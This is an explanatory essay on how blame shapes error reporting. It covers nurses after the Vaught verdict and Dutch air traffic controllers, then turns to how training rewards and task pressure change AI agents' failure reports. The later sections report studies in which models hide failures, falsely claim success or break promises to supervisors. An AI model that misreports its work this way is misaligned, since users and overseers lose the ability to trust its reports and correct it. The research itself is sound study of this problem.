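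Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some had themselves been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, after reporting minor mistakes that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

The nurses also described becoming more careful. One said she would be more cautious about overriding a drug cabinet. Some would no longer act on a doctor's spoken order and waited for a written one, even if this delayed care. Fear of punishment may therefore prevent some errors but create other risks.

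Eight volunteers are too few to show how common these reactions were, and the researchers didn't track whether any of them reported fewer errors. The Washington State Nurses Association surveyed nurses after an earlier case, in which a nurse miscalculated a dose and a child died. According to Dekeseredy and colleagues, half of those nurses felt that an error would count against them, and nearly a third were hesitant to report errors because of punitive measures and management's reactions. Without a survey from before the case, it is impossible to say how many already felt that way. Staff surveys also find plenty of similar worry in years without a famous prosecution.

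### Hospital reports around the verdict

No one seems to have published a count of nurses' reports of their own errors before and after the Vaught verdict. The nearest substitute comes from Pennsylvania, the only US state that requires acute care facilities to report every event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. *Patient safety trends in 2021* (Kepner and Jones, 2022) lists 288,882 reports for the year before the verdict. *Patient Safety Trends in 2022* (Kepner and Jones, 2023) lists 256,679, which is 11.1% fewer.

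The details suggest that something other than the verdict caused the drop, although the nursing associations had predicted one. Three facilities accounted for 58% of it. Reports from all other facilities fell by about 13,600, less than 5% of the previous year's total. In a later update, Kepner put the hospital rate for 2022 at 27.9 reports per 1,000 patient days, 5.4% below 2021. It was the third yearly fall in a row, so the decline began well before the verdict. The rate was also slightly higher over all of 2022 than over the first half, the opposite of what we would expect if the March verdict had a lasting effect.

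Reports then recovered to 287,997 in 2023, almost as many as in 2021, according to *Patient Safety Trends in 2023* (Kepner and Jones, 2024). Medication errors, the kind of mistake Vaught had made, grew more as a share of reports than any other type of event.

The verdict could still have had an effect. If one report in ten comes from someone disclosing a mistake that could have stayed hidden, and the verdict led people to withhold 30% of those reports, the total would fall by only 3%, less than the hospital rate fell in 2022. A serious loss of honesty could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the count.

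*Adverse events rose 19% in 2022, Joint Commission finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives another American count that rose in the same year. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 1,441 reports of "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe harm. These events are hard to conceal, and only 2% concerned the management of medicines, so the rise is little evidence of whether nurses were disclosing hidden errors.

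ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, recommends tracking the reports staff make about themselves separately from anonymous reports, because a rise in self-reports may mean that staff feel safe, while a rise in anonymous reports may mean the opposite. If hospitals had published both figures by month for 2021 and 2022, the data would be a much better test of the predictions about Vaught's case than combined totals.

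### Dutch air traffic controllers

The best available count of reports after visible blame comes from aviation. On a foggy day in December 1998, an assistant air traffic controller at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport misunderstood which side of a runway a tow truck was on and operated the wrong stop light. A controller then wrongly concluded that the truck, which was towing a KLM Boeing 747, had already crossed the runway, and cleared a Delta Air Lines plane for take-off. The Delta pilots saw the 747 ahead and abandoned their take-off, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

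Prosecutors charged two air traffic controllers and an assistant, and the courts convicted all three without imposing a punishment. The Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) says that the number of serious incidents that LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, reported about itself then roughly halved, and that controllers refused to file such reports, explaining, "I'm not going to write myself a ticket." LVNL (2024) says that safety reports "tumbled", and calls this one of the only cases in air traffic control where the damage that prosecution does to reporting has been shown with numbers.

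The halving of reports is hard to explain unless controllers became less willing to report. Otherwise, they would have had to start making or noticing half as many serious mistakes within a short period. The reason they gave for not reporting makes fear an even more plausible explanation.

The figure warrants caution because it comes from LVNL, which opposed the prosecution and had an interest in stressing the damage. LVNL's account also gives no yearly numbers. The timing is unclear. LVNL dates the drop to the convictions in 2002, while FlightGlobal links it to the prosecution in 2000.

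LVNL, the controllers' employer, had not blamed them. It was furious with the prosecutors and argued that it should have been the defendant, since it had trained the staff, built the system and devised the procedure. Reports still fell, and the lack of a criminal sentence doesn't seem to have reassured the controllers much either. A manager who reacts well to a disclosed mistake may not be able to reassure staff who think their report could reach someone harsher.

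Astrid Nienhuis, who prosecuted the case, defends it as the "solid start of Just Culture". A *just culture* doesn't punish people for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but it doesn't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. Nienhuis thinks the prosecution was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out altogether. Ideally, she wanted the industry to handle its own incidents so responsibly that prosecutors had nothing left to do. The case may well have pushed both sides towards the agreement they later reached, but in the meantime, if LVNL's figure is right, it lost information about roughly half of its serious incidents.

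The effect may not have reached far beyond the Netherlands. Erik Merckx, then head of safety enhancement at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had not seen a similar drop in reporting across Europe, according to FlightGlobal, though Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still young. In *Just Culture*, a 2019 opinion piece, Brüggen considers it legitimate to assume that Swiss controllers report less after a Swiss court convicted one of them, but he gives no count of reports.

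Distance from the case could also explain why Pennsylvania's reports showed no clear change after the Vaught verdict. Dutch controllers all worked for the same organisation under the same country's prosecutors, so the convictions were strong evidence of each controller's own risk. A nurse in Pittsburgh had a different employer from Vaught's and lived in a different state, and might reasonably have learned less from the verdict.

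### When colleagues think the punishment is fair

A punishment should frighten onlookers less if they think the person punished was reckless. The worker in the earlier numerical example believed that 30% of leaders were punishers, and raised his estimate to 77% after seeing his new leader punish an admitted mistake. Suppose that punishers and other leaders alike punish reckless conduct 90% of the time. If the worker knows that his colleague was reckless, he learns nothing from the punishment about how this leader treats honest mistakes, and his estimate stays at 30%. If he thinks there is an even chance that it was an honest mistake, his estimate rises to 42%.

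A leader who punishes someone for good reason would therefore do less damage if she could tell the rest of the team why. On a hospital ward she often can't, because disciplinary matters are confidential. Her staff then have to guess, and they will probably hear the punished colleague's version first.

Professionals don't always take their colleague's side. The Public Prosecution Service recounts an online meeting at which members and guests of the Royal Netherlands Aeronautical Association judged a real case. A pilot had flown low and straight towards a gliding field and had to swerve to avoid a glider. Only 7% would have dropped the case outright, while 35% favoured a conditional dismissal, 35% a fine and 23% a flying ban. The glider's occupants had reported the pilot, who insisted he had broken no rules. The prosecutor eventually fined him by agreement. That should give other pilots little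 reason to hide their own mistakes, because the case didn't start with an admission.

Nurses' reactions to Vaught's case ranged from disbelief at such an egregious error to outrage at the prosecution, according to Dekeseredy and colleagues. A nurse who thinks she could never make that error may feel that the verdict doesn't concern her. But the nurses interviewed were particularly troubled that Vaught had followed the reporting procedure and her hospital had not stood by her. Even someone who considers the punishment fair for the error could conclude that it is safer not to report one. The study didn't compare how nurses with different views of the verdict went on to report, so it can't show how much perceived fairness affects reporting.

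### Protection and its exclusions

Some authorities have tried to encourage reporting by promising protection. Without protection, people may not use a reporting system at all. FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol* reports that the organisation's safety chiefs thought many European countries had failed to protect their reporting systems from the law, so nobody dared to use them.

The best-known American scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details from the reports. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives any fine or licence suspension, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. Pilots also avoid the problem of an unpredictable boss, because they report to an agency that can't discipline them.

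Denmark went further and guaranteed confidentiality and immunity from prosecution by law. Moxon describes a European workshop that cited the Danish law as a successful example. Participants also heard about the drop in Dutch reports.

The Netherlands has had its own protection since 2007. According to LVNL, the authorities do not prosecute a violation they learn of only through a mandatory report, unless it involved intent or gross negligence. When they can prosecute, they may not use the report as evidence against the person who filed it. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to obtain data from a company's internal safety investigation after such a report.

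Prosecutors may, however, use a report as evidence against other people. A controller who reports an incident involving a colleague may protect himself but expose the colleague. This could discourage reporting, because the auditors in the scenario experiments were less willing to report a colleague's error when the colleague would suffer for it.

These exclusions largely answer the objection that protection excuses recklessness, because they limit protection mainly to ordinary mistakes. A pilot who deliberately breaks a safety rule can't escape prosecution by reporting it, and a Dutch prosecutor who learns of gross negligence from an anonymous tip can still act on it. Kaplow and Shavell's theory of lower sanctions for self-reporting implies that the authorities give up little deterrence when they spare people who report mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

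But the exclusions make the promise less reassuring. Before reporting a mistake, a controller has to guess whether a prosecutor would call it gross negligence, and the Public Prosecution Service acknowledges a large grey area. Dutch prosecutors, the authorities and the industry meet four times a year to discuss concrete cases and narrow that area. LVNL says that, as of 2024, no prosecution had begun in civil commercial aviation for more than ten years. Controllers may find that record more convincing than the wording of the law.

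Dutch prosecutors also count openness in a person's favour and may treat a failure to take responsibility as a reason to prosecute. This reduces the honesty penalty by making it safer to disclose a mistake and riskier to hide one.

Kentucky chose a different kind of protection after the Vaught case. In March 2024 it passed a law that shields health workers from prosecution for harm they cause by act or omission in their medical work. Exceptions include wilful and malicious acts. As Dekeseredy and colleagues describe it, the immunity covers the harmful act whether or not the worker reported it, so a nurse who hides an honest mistake is as safe from prosecution as one who admits it. The law removes one reason to fear disclosure but adds no incentive to disclose, and it wouldn't stop a hospital from firing a nurse, as Vanderbilt did.

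### Why reports may rise for other reasons

LVNL says it now has an excellent reporting culture, but its account gives no count of reports since 2007. Even a large increase would be hard to interpret, because the Dutch government introduced the protection while implementing a European directive on incident reporting. Controllers were therefore promised protection and given a legal duty to report at the same time. They may have reported more because they felt safer, because they had to, or because the long public argument had made everyone aware of the system.

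Staff at two American health systems, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, reported more errors in the year after Vaught's conviction, according to Becker's Hospital Review. At Hackensack, pressure from COVID-19 had eased, leaving staff more time for paperwork. The system had also connected its reporting form to patients' electronic records, so staff no longer had to switch between programs, and had begun recognising an employee each month for reporting a problem before it caused serious harm. Cleveland Clinic credited its broader safety strategy and its just-culture policy. The totals don't show how much any of these contributed.

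Hackensack also learned from someone else's mistake by changing its drug cabinets. Staff who override the system now have to type five characters of a drug's name instead of one, which would have stopped "VE" from bringing up vecuronium. The change should reduce reports of this type of error even as other measures encourage reporting.

Researchers could separate the effect of protection from the effect of an easier form by comparing different kinds of report. An easier form should increase reports of both broken equipment and people's own mistakes, whereas protection from blame should mainly increase reports of mistakes. Suppose a hospital introduces both changes, and reports of broken equipment rise from 100 to 150 while reports of staff's own mistakes rise from 40 to 100. If the form raises both kinds by the same proportion, it accounts for a rise from 40 to 60 in reports of mistakes. The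 remaining rise, from 60 to 100, is a better estimate of the effect of protection than the full rise. A hospital could get better evidence by introducing the protection on randomly chosen wards first.

### Fear and inconsistency in other workplaces

Most of the evidence about blame within a single company or ward is testimony. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a review panel interviewed and surveyed workers at BP's five American refineries. Sloof and colleagues quote the panel's finding that many workers, particularly at three of the sites, believed that some incidents and near misses went unreported for reasons including "fear of being blamed or retaliated against".

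The workers were looking back after a disaster, which may have made them more critical, but the panel found significant doubt at all five refineries about whether people reported minor incidents, so hindsight about Texas City is unlikely to fully explain the doubt. The findings still reflect workers' beliefs about how often others kept quiet, and "reasons including fear" could also include a belief that reporting was futile, habit or lack of time.

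*The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety* (Machen, Jani and colleagues, 2019) reviews 42 articles. In one of them, researchers studied an intensive care unit in a Brazilian hospital that had no tolerance for errors and frequently fired staff who made serious medication errors. They concluded that this approach strengthened a culture of fear and punishment. Attention stayed on the person who had made the error, and the processes behind it didn't improve. Machen and colleagues describe similar links between blame and poor reporting elsewhere, but they didn't assess the quality of the studies they included.

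A boss can also discourage disclosure by being unpredictable. For *Understanding error culture in veterinary medicine* (2026), Montag, Kleinsorgen and colleagues surveyed 1,102 vets in German-speaking countries. One wrote that reactions in their practice were "very personal" and that the same incident was judged differently depending on who was involved. Another complained that old mistakes kept coming up in front of others. Nearly a third of respondents rated support from supervisors as completely missing, and another third said it needed improvement.

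If a boss forgives her favourites and humiliates everyone else, the favourites may keep disclosing mistakes while the others stop. She would then hear mostly about the errors of people she already trusts, and might think the rest of the practice was doing well.

The survey also suggests that fear of supervisors is only one reason for silence, and not the most common. Of the 246 vets who said they had never reported an error, 130 had considered their errors irrelevant, 46 feared the reaction of the animal's owner, and 24 were concerned about a supervisor's emotional reaction. Some may have found it easier to call an error irrelevant than to admit fear. But others probably misjudged what was worth reporting, and a kinder supervisor wouldn't correct that without also explaining which errors to report.

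### Nurses who report to protect themselves

Fear can also increase reporting. A review by Machen and colleagues cites two British studies in which nurses reported more errors, or kept more thorough records, to protect themselves from litigation or punishment. In another British study in the review, nurses were more afraid of discipline or dismissal than doctors and pharmacists. Yet nurses and pharmacists said they would report any error, whereas doctors were more likely to report one if the patient got worse.

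Professional habit may explain part of this difference, but the nurses' behaviour also makes sense if they fear punishment for hiding a mistake more than punishment for disclosing it. Suppose that a nurse who discloses an error faces a penalty of 10 units, and that a hidden error has a one in five chance of being discovered. If the penalty on discovery is 40 units, the average penalty for hiding is 8, and she is better off keeping quiet. If the hospital becomes harsher and raises the penalty on discovery to 100, the average is 20, and she is better off reporting. The same harshness would have the opposite effect if it fell mainly on people who disclosed.

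This could explain why the word "punitive" appears in accounts of both more and less reporting. Vaught's case frightened nurses because she had reported her error and suffered anyway. A hospital that fired a nurse for falsifying a patient's chart to hide a mistake would instead show its staff that it punishes concealment.

A rise in defensive reporting is also less useful than it looks. A nurse who files a report mainly to protect herself has a reason to describe the event in the way that makes her look best. The West Virginia nurses whom Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed expected some nurses to respond to the Vaught case by playing down their errors or blaming someone else. A manager could then receive more reports and still not learn, for example, that the wrong drug was easy to pick up.

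## How graders' scores change an AI agent's failure reports

AI developers can train the same model many times, check every answer it gives and count the failures it doesn't mention. This comes close to rerunning a hospital's year under a different manager and comparing the error reports, which nobody can do. Instead of a manager's reaction, the model gets a score from a *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model.

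### How a score reaches the report

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make words in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Under an *outcome-only reward*, the score depends on whether the task succeeded, not on what the model said about it.

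Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a puzzle and three succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the mean score is 0.375. Every word in a successful attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and every word in a failed attempt gets −0.375. If a failed attempt ends with "this attempt failed", those words also get −0.375, even though they are accurate and useful.

That looks like a punishment for candour, but a failed attempt that ended in silence also gets −0.375. The honesty penalty is therefore zero. Suppose the model reports 60% of its failures. In the simplest version of the training rule, each report it makes lowers its tendency to report by 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15, and each silent ending raises it by 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.225. (The units are log-odds, before the program scales them down to a small step.)

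| Among five failures | Net push on reporting |
|---|---|
| 4 reports, 1 silent ending | −0.375 |
| 3 reports, 2 silent endings | 0 |
| 2 reports, 3 silent endings | +0.375 |

We would expect this model to report failure three times out of five, and at that ratio the pushes toward and away from reporting cancel out. Any other ratio makes the model more or less likely to report by chance, and the reward does nothing to reverse the change.

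We can't work out the effect on a real model's candour from the arithmetic in this example alone. The same weights produce everything a model writes, so as phrases that announce success become more likely in successful attempts, they may become more likely in failed ones too. A model that stops to report a failure also gives up a search that might still have succeeded, so the reward favours carrying on.

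### Twenty trainings of one model

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check any answer, so the researchers knew about every failure.

They first trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report failures, using 1,000 examples, 135 of which ended in an accurate failure report. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward. Each step used eight attempts at each of four puzzles. They repeated this training 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the model's random choices as it writes.

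They tested each finished model 24 times on each of 20 puzzles that the starting model had failed and reported failing. The models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of these attempts. The share of failures they reported varied more, from 25.7% to 90.3%, with a standard deviation across the 20 training runs 3.9 times that of the solve rate. Two developers could therefore use the same training method and get similarly capable models, one that reports nine in ten of its failures and another that reports one in four.

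The average reporting rate changed little, from 67.7% of failures on these puzzles for the starting model to 62.8% for the 20 trained models. Ten of the trained models reported a larger share of their failures than the starting model did, and ten reported a smaller share. At this stage, the outcome-only reward had spread the models' reporting rates apart more than it had lowered them.

When the models didn't report a failure, some just gave a wrong answer, and others claimed success. One wrote "Yes! Verify: 18 - 5 = 13, 13 - 3 = 10" and then submitted an expression that comes to 15. The models made such false claims after 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the training run.

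Some of the variation is in wording. The main measure looked for phrases such as "unable to find" or "closest", so a model that had learned to admit failure in other words would appear less candid than it was. With the broadest set of phrases, the standard deviation of reporting across trainings fell from 0.185 to 0.113, still more than twice that of the solve rate. The choice of puzzles didn't create the spread either. Reporting still ranged from 12% to 88% on 80 other puzzles that the researchers hadn't selected for their reported failures.

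These figures also don't quite measure reporting propensity, because they include failures that the model may not have noticed. Feng and colleagues restarted failed attempts at the point where a report could begin. When they inserted the paragraph break that preceded reports in the training examples, models admitted failure more often, and the standard deviation across training runs fell from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt wrong did not make the models more consistent. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from whether they start a report. But the experiment can't show whether a model that reported nothing had noticed its error.

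The researchers found similar instability in a second model family, OLMo, and in a route-finding task, where reporting ranged from 0% to 98.6%. Reporting varied much less in small tests of other families, including Gemma and Phi.

Whether outcome-only reward also suppresses candour is less settled than the main result suggests. Feng and colleagues continued training three of the small models to 600 steps, and their reporting fell to 4%, 0% and 0% on the main measure, or 10% to 22% on the broadest one. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, reporting averaged 32% after 300 steps, compared with 80% in matched runs that discouraged the model from drifting from its starting behaviour. Five of the larger models trained for 600 steps ended between 0% and 92%. Longer training may reduce candour at different speeds in different runs, but there are too few runs to say.

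### Why the trainings diverged

Tiny rounding differences were enough to change the outcome of training. In one test, the researchers kept the random seed fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch of attempts into smaller pieces. This slightly affects the rounding, not the underlying mathematics. Across six ways of splitting the batches, the reporting rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Five exact replays of one setup gave identical results.

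The models could also diverge in the second half of training. Feng and colleagues saved one model at the halfway point and continued training it from there ten times, changing only the random choices in its later attempts. The ten versions ended up reporting between 11.2% and 88.0% of their failures. This was the most extreme of eight such tests. In a typical one, the standard deviation of the reporting rate was about 10 percentage points.

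A further experiment suggests that the instability doesn't come from failure itself. The researchers added the phrase "Thanks for the question." to a random half of the training examples, and the phrase had no effect on the reward. After reinforcement learning, some models never used it and others used it 90% of the time. The researchers then tied the phrase to a visible marker in the prompt, so that the examples included it after marker A and left it out after marker B. The phrase still had no effect on the reward, but 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

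A habit with a clear cue can therefore persist even when the reward doesn't cover it. Failure is a harder cue to respond to than a printed marker because the model has to detect the failure first.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the negative credit on reports affects how often the agent reports. Reports received negative credit in all 517 relevant groups of attempts, which was inevitable because reports appear in failed attempts, which score below their group's average. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, they exempted the report's words from this credit, and reporting rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

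Larger follow-ups didn't confirm the effect. The average rise on Countdown was about 5 points with both 15 and 20 pairs, and the average on the route-finding task fell by less than 1 point with 20 pairs. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, though the larger Countdown test is compatible with a rise of up to 15 points. In another test, the researchers removed the negative credit from failures. The trainings were no more consistent, and the models solved about 6 percentage points fewer puzzles. The −0.375 on an honest sentence doesn't explain most of what happened.

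### Preserving candour or paying for it

Developers can try to preserve a starting model's candour by penalising drift. Feng and colleagues compared how likely each word was under the starting model and under the current one. If r is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, the penalty on that word is:

0.04 × (eʳ − r − 1)

The penalty is zero if a word's probability hasn't changed and grows as the probability rises or falls. If a word has become half as likely, the part in brackets is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. The researchers applied the penalty only to failed attempts that were in the right format.

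| | Standard deviation of reporting, without / with penalty | Average reporting, without / with penalty | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 20 pairs | 0.189 / 0.089 | 63% / 68% | −6 points |
| Larger model, 19 pairs | 0.281 / 0.090 | 32% / 80% | +7 points |

The penalty made reporting much more consistent in both models. In the smaller model, part of the improvement came from slower learning, but among models with about the same solve rate, the penalty still reduced the standard deviation by about a third from 0.139. In the larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings fell from 21% to 2%.

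Feng and colleagues detected no benefit when they applied the penalty only around the point where a report could begin, to protect only the words of the report and leave the rest of the model free to learn. Applying it only to the failed reasoning before that point worked about as well as the full penalty, and reduced the number of solved puzzles by about as much. The reduction may occur because the model learns to solve puzzles by changing that same reasoning.

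A drift penalty can preserve only the habits a model already has, so if the starting model bluffs, the penalty will tend to preserve the bluffing. Developers who can recognise an accurate report may prefer to reward it directly.

In the earlier example of eight attempts, suppose the agent accurately reported three of the five failures and didn't report the other two. The grader now adds 0.2 for any accurate report, including those for the three successes. Successes score 1.2, reported failures 0.2 and silent failures 0, so the mean is 0.525. Subtracting the mean gives a reported failure a credit of −0.325 and a silent one −0.525. Both are still negative, but reporting a failure is now better than hiding it, so training will steadily favour reporting.

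In a small test on Countdown, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding reports directly could create or restore reporting as long as some of the model's attempts still included reports. In programming tasks, some models had stopped producing them, and the reward alone brought back no accurate failure reports. The grader can't reward a report that the model never writes, just as a leader can't reward admissions of mistakes from a team that has stopped making them.

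Combining the reward with a drift penalty can keep reports from disappearing. But it didn't reliably keep them accurate when the researchers used a corrupted reward that favored claiming the tests had passed.

### Graders that read the report

A program checks Countdown answers, so the model's description of its work can't get a wrong answer passed. Many tasks have no such check, and the grader has to judge the work partly from the model's description.

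OpenAI says in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, even when the models' own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. Its example is o3, a reasoning model it released in April 2025, which sometimes said it had completed tasks that it hadn't. This explanation deserves some weight because it comes from the model's developer, but the document describes no experiment that isolates the grader's role.

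With a grader like this, the honesty penalty is above zero. If the grader passes 30% of false claims of success, for example, a false claim scores 0.3 on average and an honest failure report scores 0, so training steadily favours the false claim. In the Countdown experiments, by contrast, hiding a failure and reporting it received the same score.

A reward for accurate reports can reverse this, but it may have to be large. Let q be the chance that a false claim gets past the grader, and r the extra credit for a report the grader accepts, as a fraction of the credit for the task. A false claim earns credit for both the task and the report if it gets through, so it is worth q(1 + r) on average. An honest failure report is worth r, so it scores higher only if r exceeds q/(1 − q). With q at 30%, r has to be above 0.43, so the 0.2 in the earlier example isn't enough. If half of all false claims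 get through, an honest failure report has to earn more than the task itself. Improving the grader's checks may be easier than offering such a large reward.

To make GPT-5 report its failures honestly, OpenAI gave it tasks that it knew the model couldn't fully complete, and rewarded it for admitting that. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that wasn't there. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's browsing tool or removed an image that the user was asking about. In tests on such coding tasks, OpenAI classified 17% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new rewards may not account for the whole drop.

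Including impossible tasks gives the grader evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own report. But a model given too many of them may learn to declare failure on difficult tasks it could have solved. Levitt and Snyder's bonus for warnings can similarly weaken employees' effort.

### Scoring the work and the report separately

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) propose scoring the task and the report separately. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled, often alongside real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so it hadn't delivered the change the user wanted. A grader that looked only at the tests would have passed both the work and the report.

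They suggest comparing three reports on the same piece of work. One of their cases shows how this might work. An agent said it had added a pop-up hint in seven places on a website, but the hint was missing from one of them, a chart button.

| Report | Score for the task | Score for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated: claims all seven places | Same | Low |
| Faithful: claims the finished places and flags the button | Same | High |
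| Over-hedged: withdraws the whole claim | Same | Low |

The over-hedged report is included because a grader that only penalises false claims rewards vagueness. If an agent makes seven claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is only 48%, while a report that claims nothing can't contain a false claim. An agent trained on such a score could learn to say less about its work, and the user would have to check everything. A manager reading defensive incident reports has much the same problem.

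Separate scores also require a grader that can tell the three reports apart. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's claims with the record of what it did. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their test, and 91% of its alarms were correct. That is accurate enough to help a reviewer, but if developers train an agent against the detector, the agent may learn to make the kinds of false claim the detector misses. Yang and colleagues raise this risk, and say that nobody has yet tested whether such feedback makes reports more faithful without slowing down the work.

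### Credit for "I don't know"

Models face a similar choice between guessing and admitting they don't know when they aren't sure of an answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that tests which measure only accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

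The 2025 paper proposes telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with confidence c then expects to score:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, at 75% it loses 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and at 90% it loses 9. With a 75% threshold, a model with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it scores better by saying that it doesn't know.

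Some older exams penalised wrong answers in a similar way. The paper recommends stating the penalty in the instructions, because a model can't choose sensibly between answering and abstaining without that information. It also recommends using this scoring in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. Otherwise a model could do well on a special honesty test and still rank below one that guesses overall.

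The rule depends on the grader recognising wrong answers. Suppose the threshold is 75% but the grader passes 30% of wrong answers. A model that is 65% sure of its answer then has a 65% + 0.3 × 35% = 75.5% chance of passing, so guessing raises its expected score. The effective threshold falls to about 64%.

Even a perfect grader can discourage a model from answering "I don't know", because a guess has a real chance of being right. But when a model has already detected that its attempt failed, it gives up nothing by reporting the failure unless the grader could have mistaken it for a success.

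### How graders differ from leaders

How leaders and graders treat an admitted failure matters less than whether they treat a hidden one worse. A nurse may disclose a mistake to a strict manager if she expects worse treatment for concealing it. Similarly, training can favour a failure report that gets a below-average score if staying silent would score even lower. Leaders and graders also need a way to check the work that doesn't rely on the admission.

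People and models learn this lesson very differently. A nurse remembers being told off, and she can decide that her manager was having a bad day or accept an apology. Training leaves a model with no memory of the attempt or its score, only slightly different probabilities for its next words. An explanation from the developer can't undo that change unless it becomes part of the training too. A single score also has little effect on a model, and each small Countdown model went through 9,600 scored attempts, whereas a worker who sees one admission punished may reasonably conclude that his leader punishes people for admitting mistakes.

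Unlike a leader's reaction on a hospital ward, a grader's score also has no onlookers. It changes the model itself, and every copy of the finished model has that change.

A model can, however, learn something like a grader's reputation from text. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete a coding task. It could keep the promise and admit that it couldn't finish, or break it.

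The researchers used versions of o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when they said the grader wanted honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The auditors who read about a blaming or a tolerant partner showed no such difference in their willingness to report their own errors.

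This evidence comes from a single training run, and the documents described situations much like the test, so the effect may differ in size for other models or tasks. But the documents are unlikely to explain the gap between the early and late versions, because both versions read the same ones. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to what it believed graders wanted. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model might behave honestly in a test only because it infers that the test is grading honesty.

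## What AI agents report when failure has stated consequences

Task instructions, like training, can change what a model reports. A user can tell a finished model what will happen if it fails. This doesn't change the model's weights, so researchers can run the same task with and without a threat and see whether its failure reports change.

### One added passage

For *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks for AI agents, set in fields such as medicine, aviation safety and finance. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools. One has routine instructions, while the other adds a passage that applies pressure (such as a deadline or penalty), offers an incentive, points out an opportunity to mislead without being caught, or sets up a conflict between goals.

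In one of the coding tasks, the agent has to repair a faulty function, and an added passage warns that accurately reporting unmodified code "may cause an immediate evaluation penalty". An agent running Claude Opus 5 found the fault and worked out the repair but never changed the file. It then reported that all tests were passing and the task was complete. The tests it could see had passed, but only because none of them ran the faulty lines. When the task didn't include the warning, the agent reported that it hadn't made the repair.

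Another model judged each run, counting it as deceptive only if the agent had seen the relevant fact and then contradicted or omitted it in a way that could mislead the report's recipient. This rule excludes failures the agent had no way of knowing about, so it comes fairly close to measuring disclosure. In a sample of 100 runs, the judge agreed with the combined verdict of five human reviewers 97% of the time.

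| Type of task | Deceptive, routine instructions | Deceptive, with added passage | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% | 41.6 |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% | 27.6 |
| Long tasks with several stages | 31.3% | 87.0% | 55.7 |

These figures are averages over nine models. Across all three types of task, the added passages raised the rate of deceptive reports by 41.64 percentage points, and every model became more deceptive on every type. A model's rate under routine instructions poorly predicted its rate with the added passages. On the long tasks, for example, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to nearly 100%.

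Some of the added passages gave instructions as well as stating a consequence. In one security task, the agent had to cancel a leaked password-like credential, but the tools failed. The passage told it to work fast and "mark it as completed in the report". An agent running DeepSeek V4-Flash did so, but it also wrote in the report that access had failed and that nobody had verified the result. This looks more like following an order than hiding a failure, and a careful reader would have noticed the contradiction. The increase of 41.64 points therefore includes obedience to instructions as well as responses to consequences.

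### Rewards and threats

In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the highest rate of deceptive reports in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the lowest rate in seven. Threats therefore did not have the largest effect, as they should have if fear of punishment were the main cause of hidden failure and AI agents resembled people in this respect.

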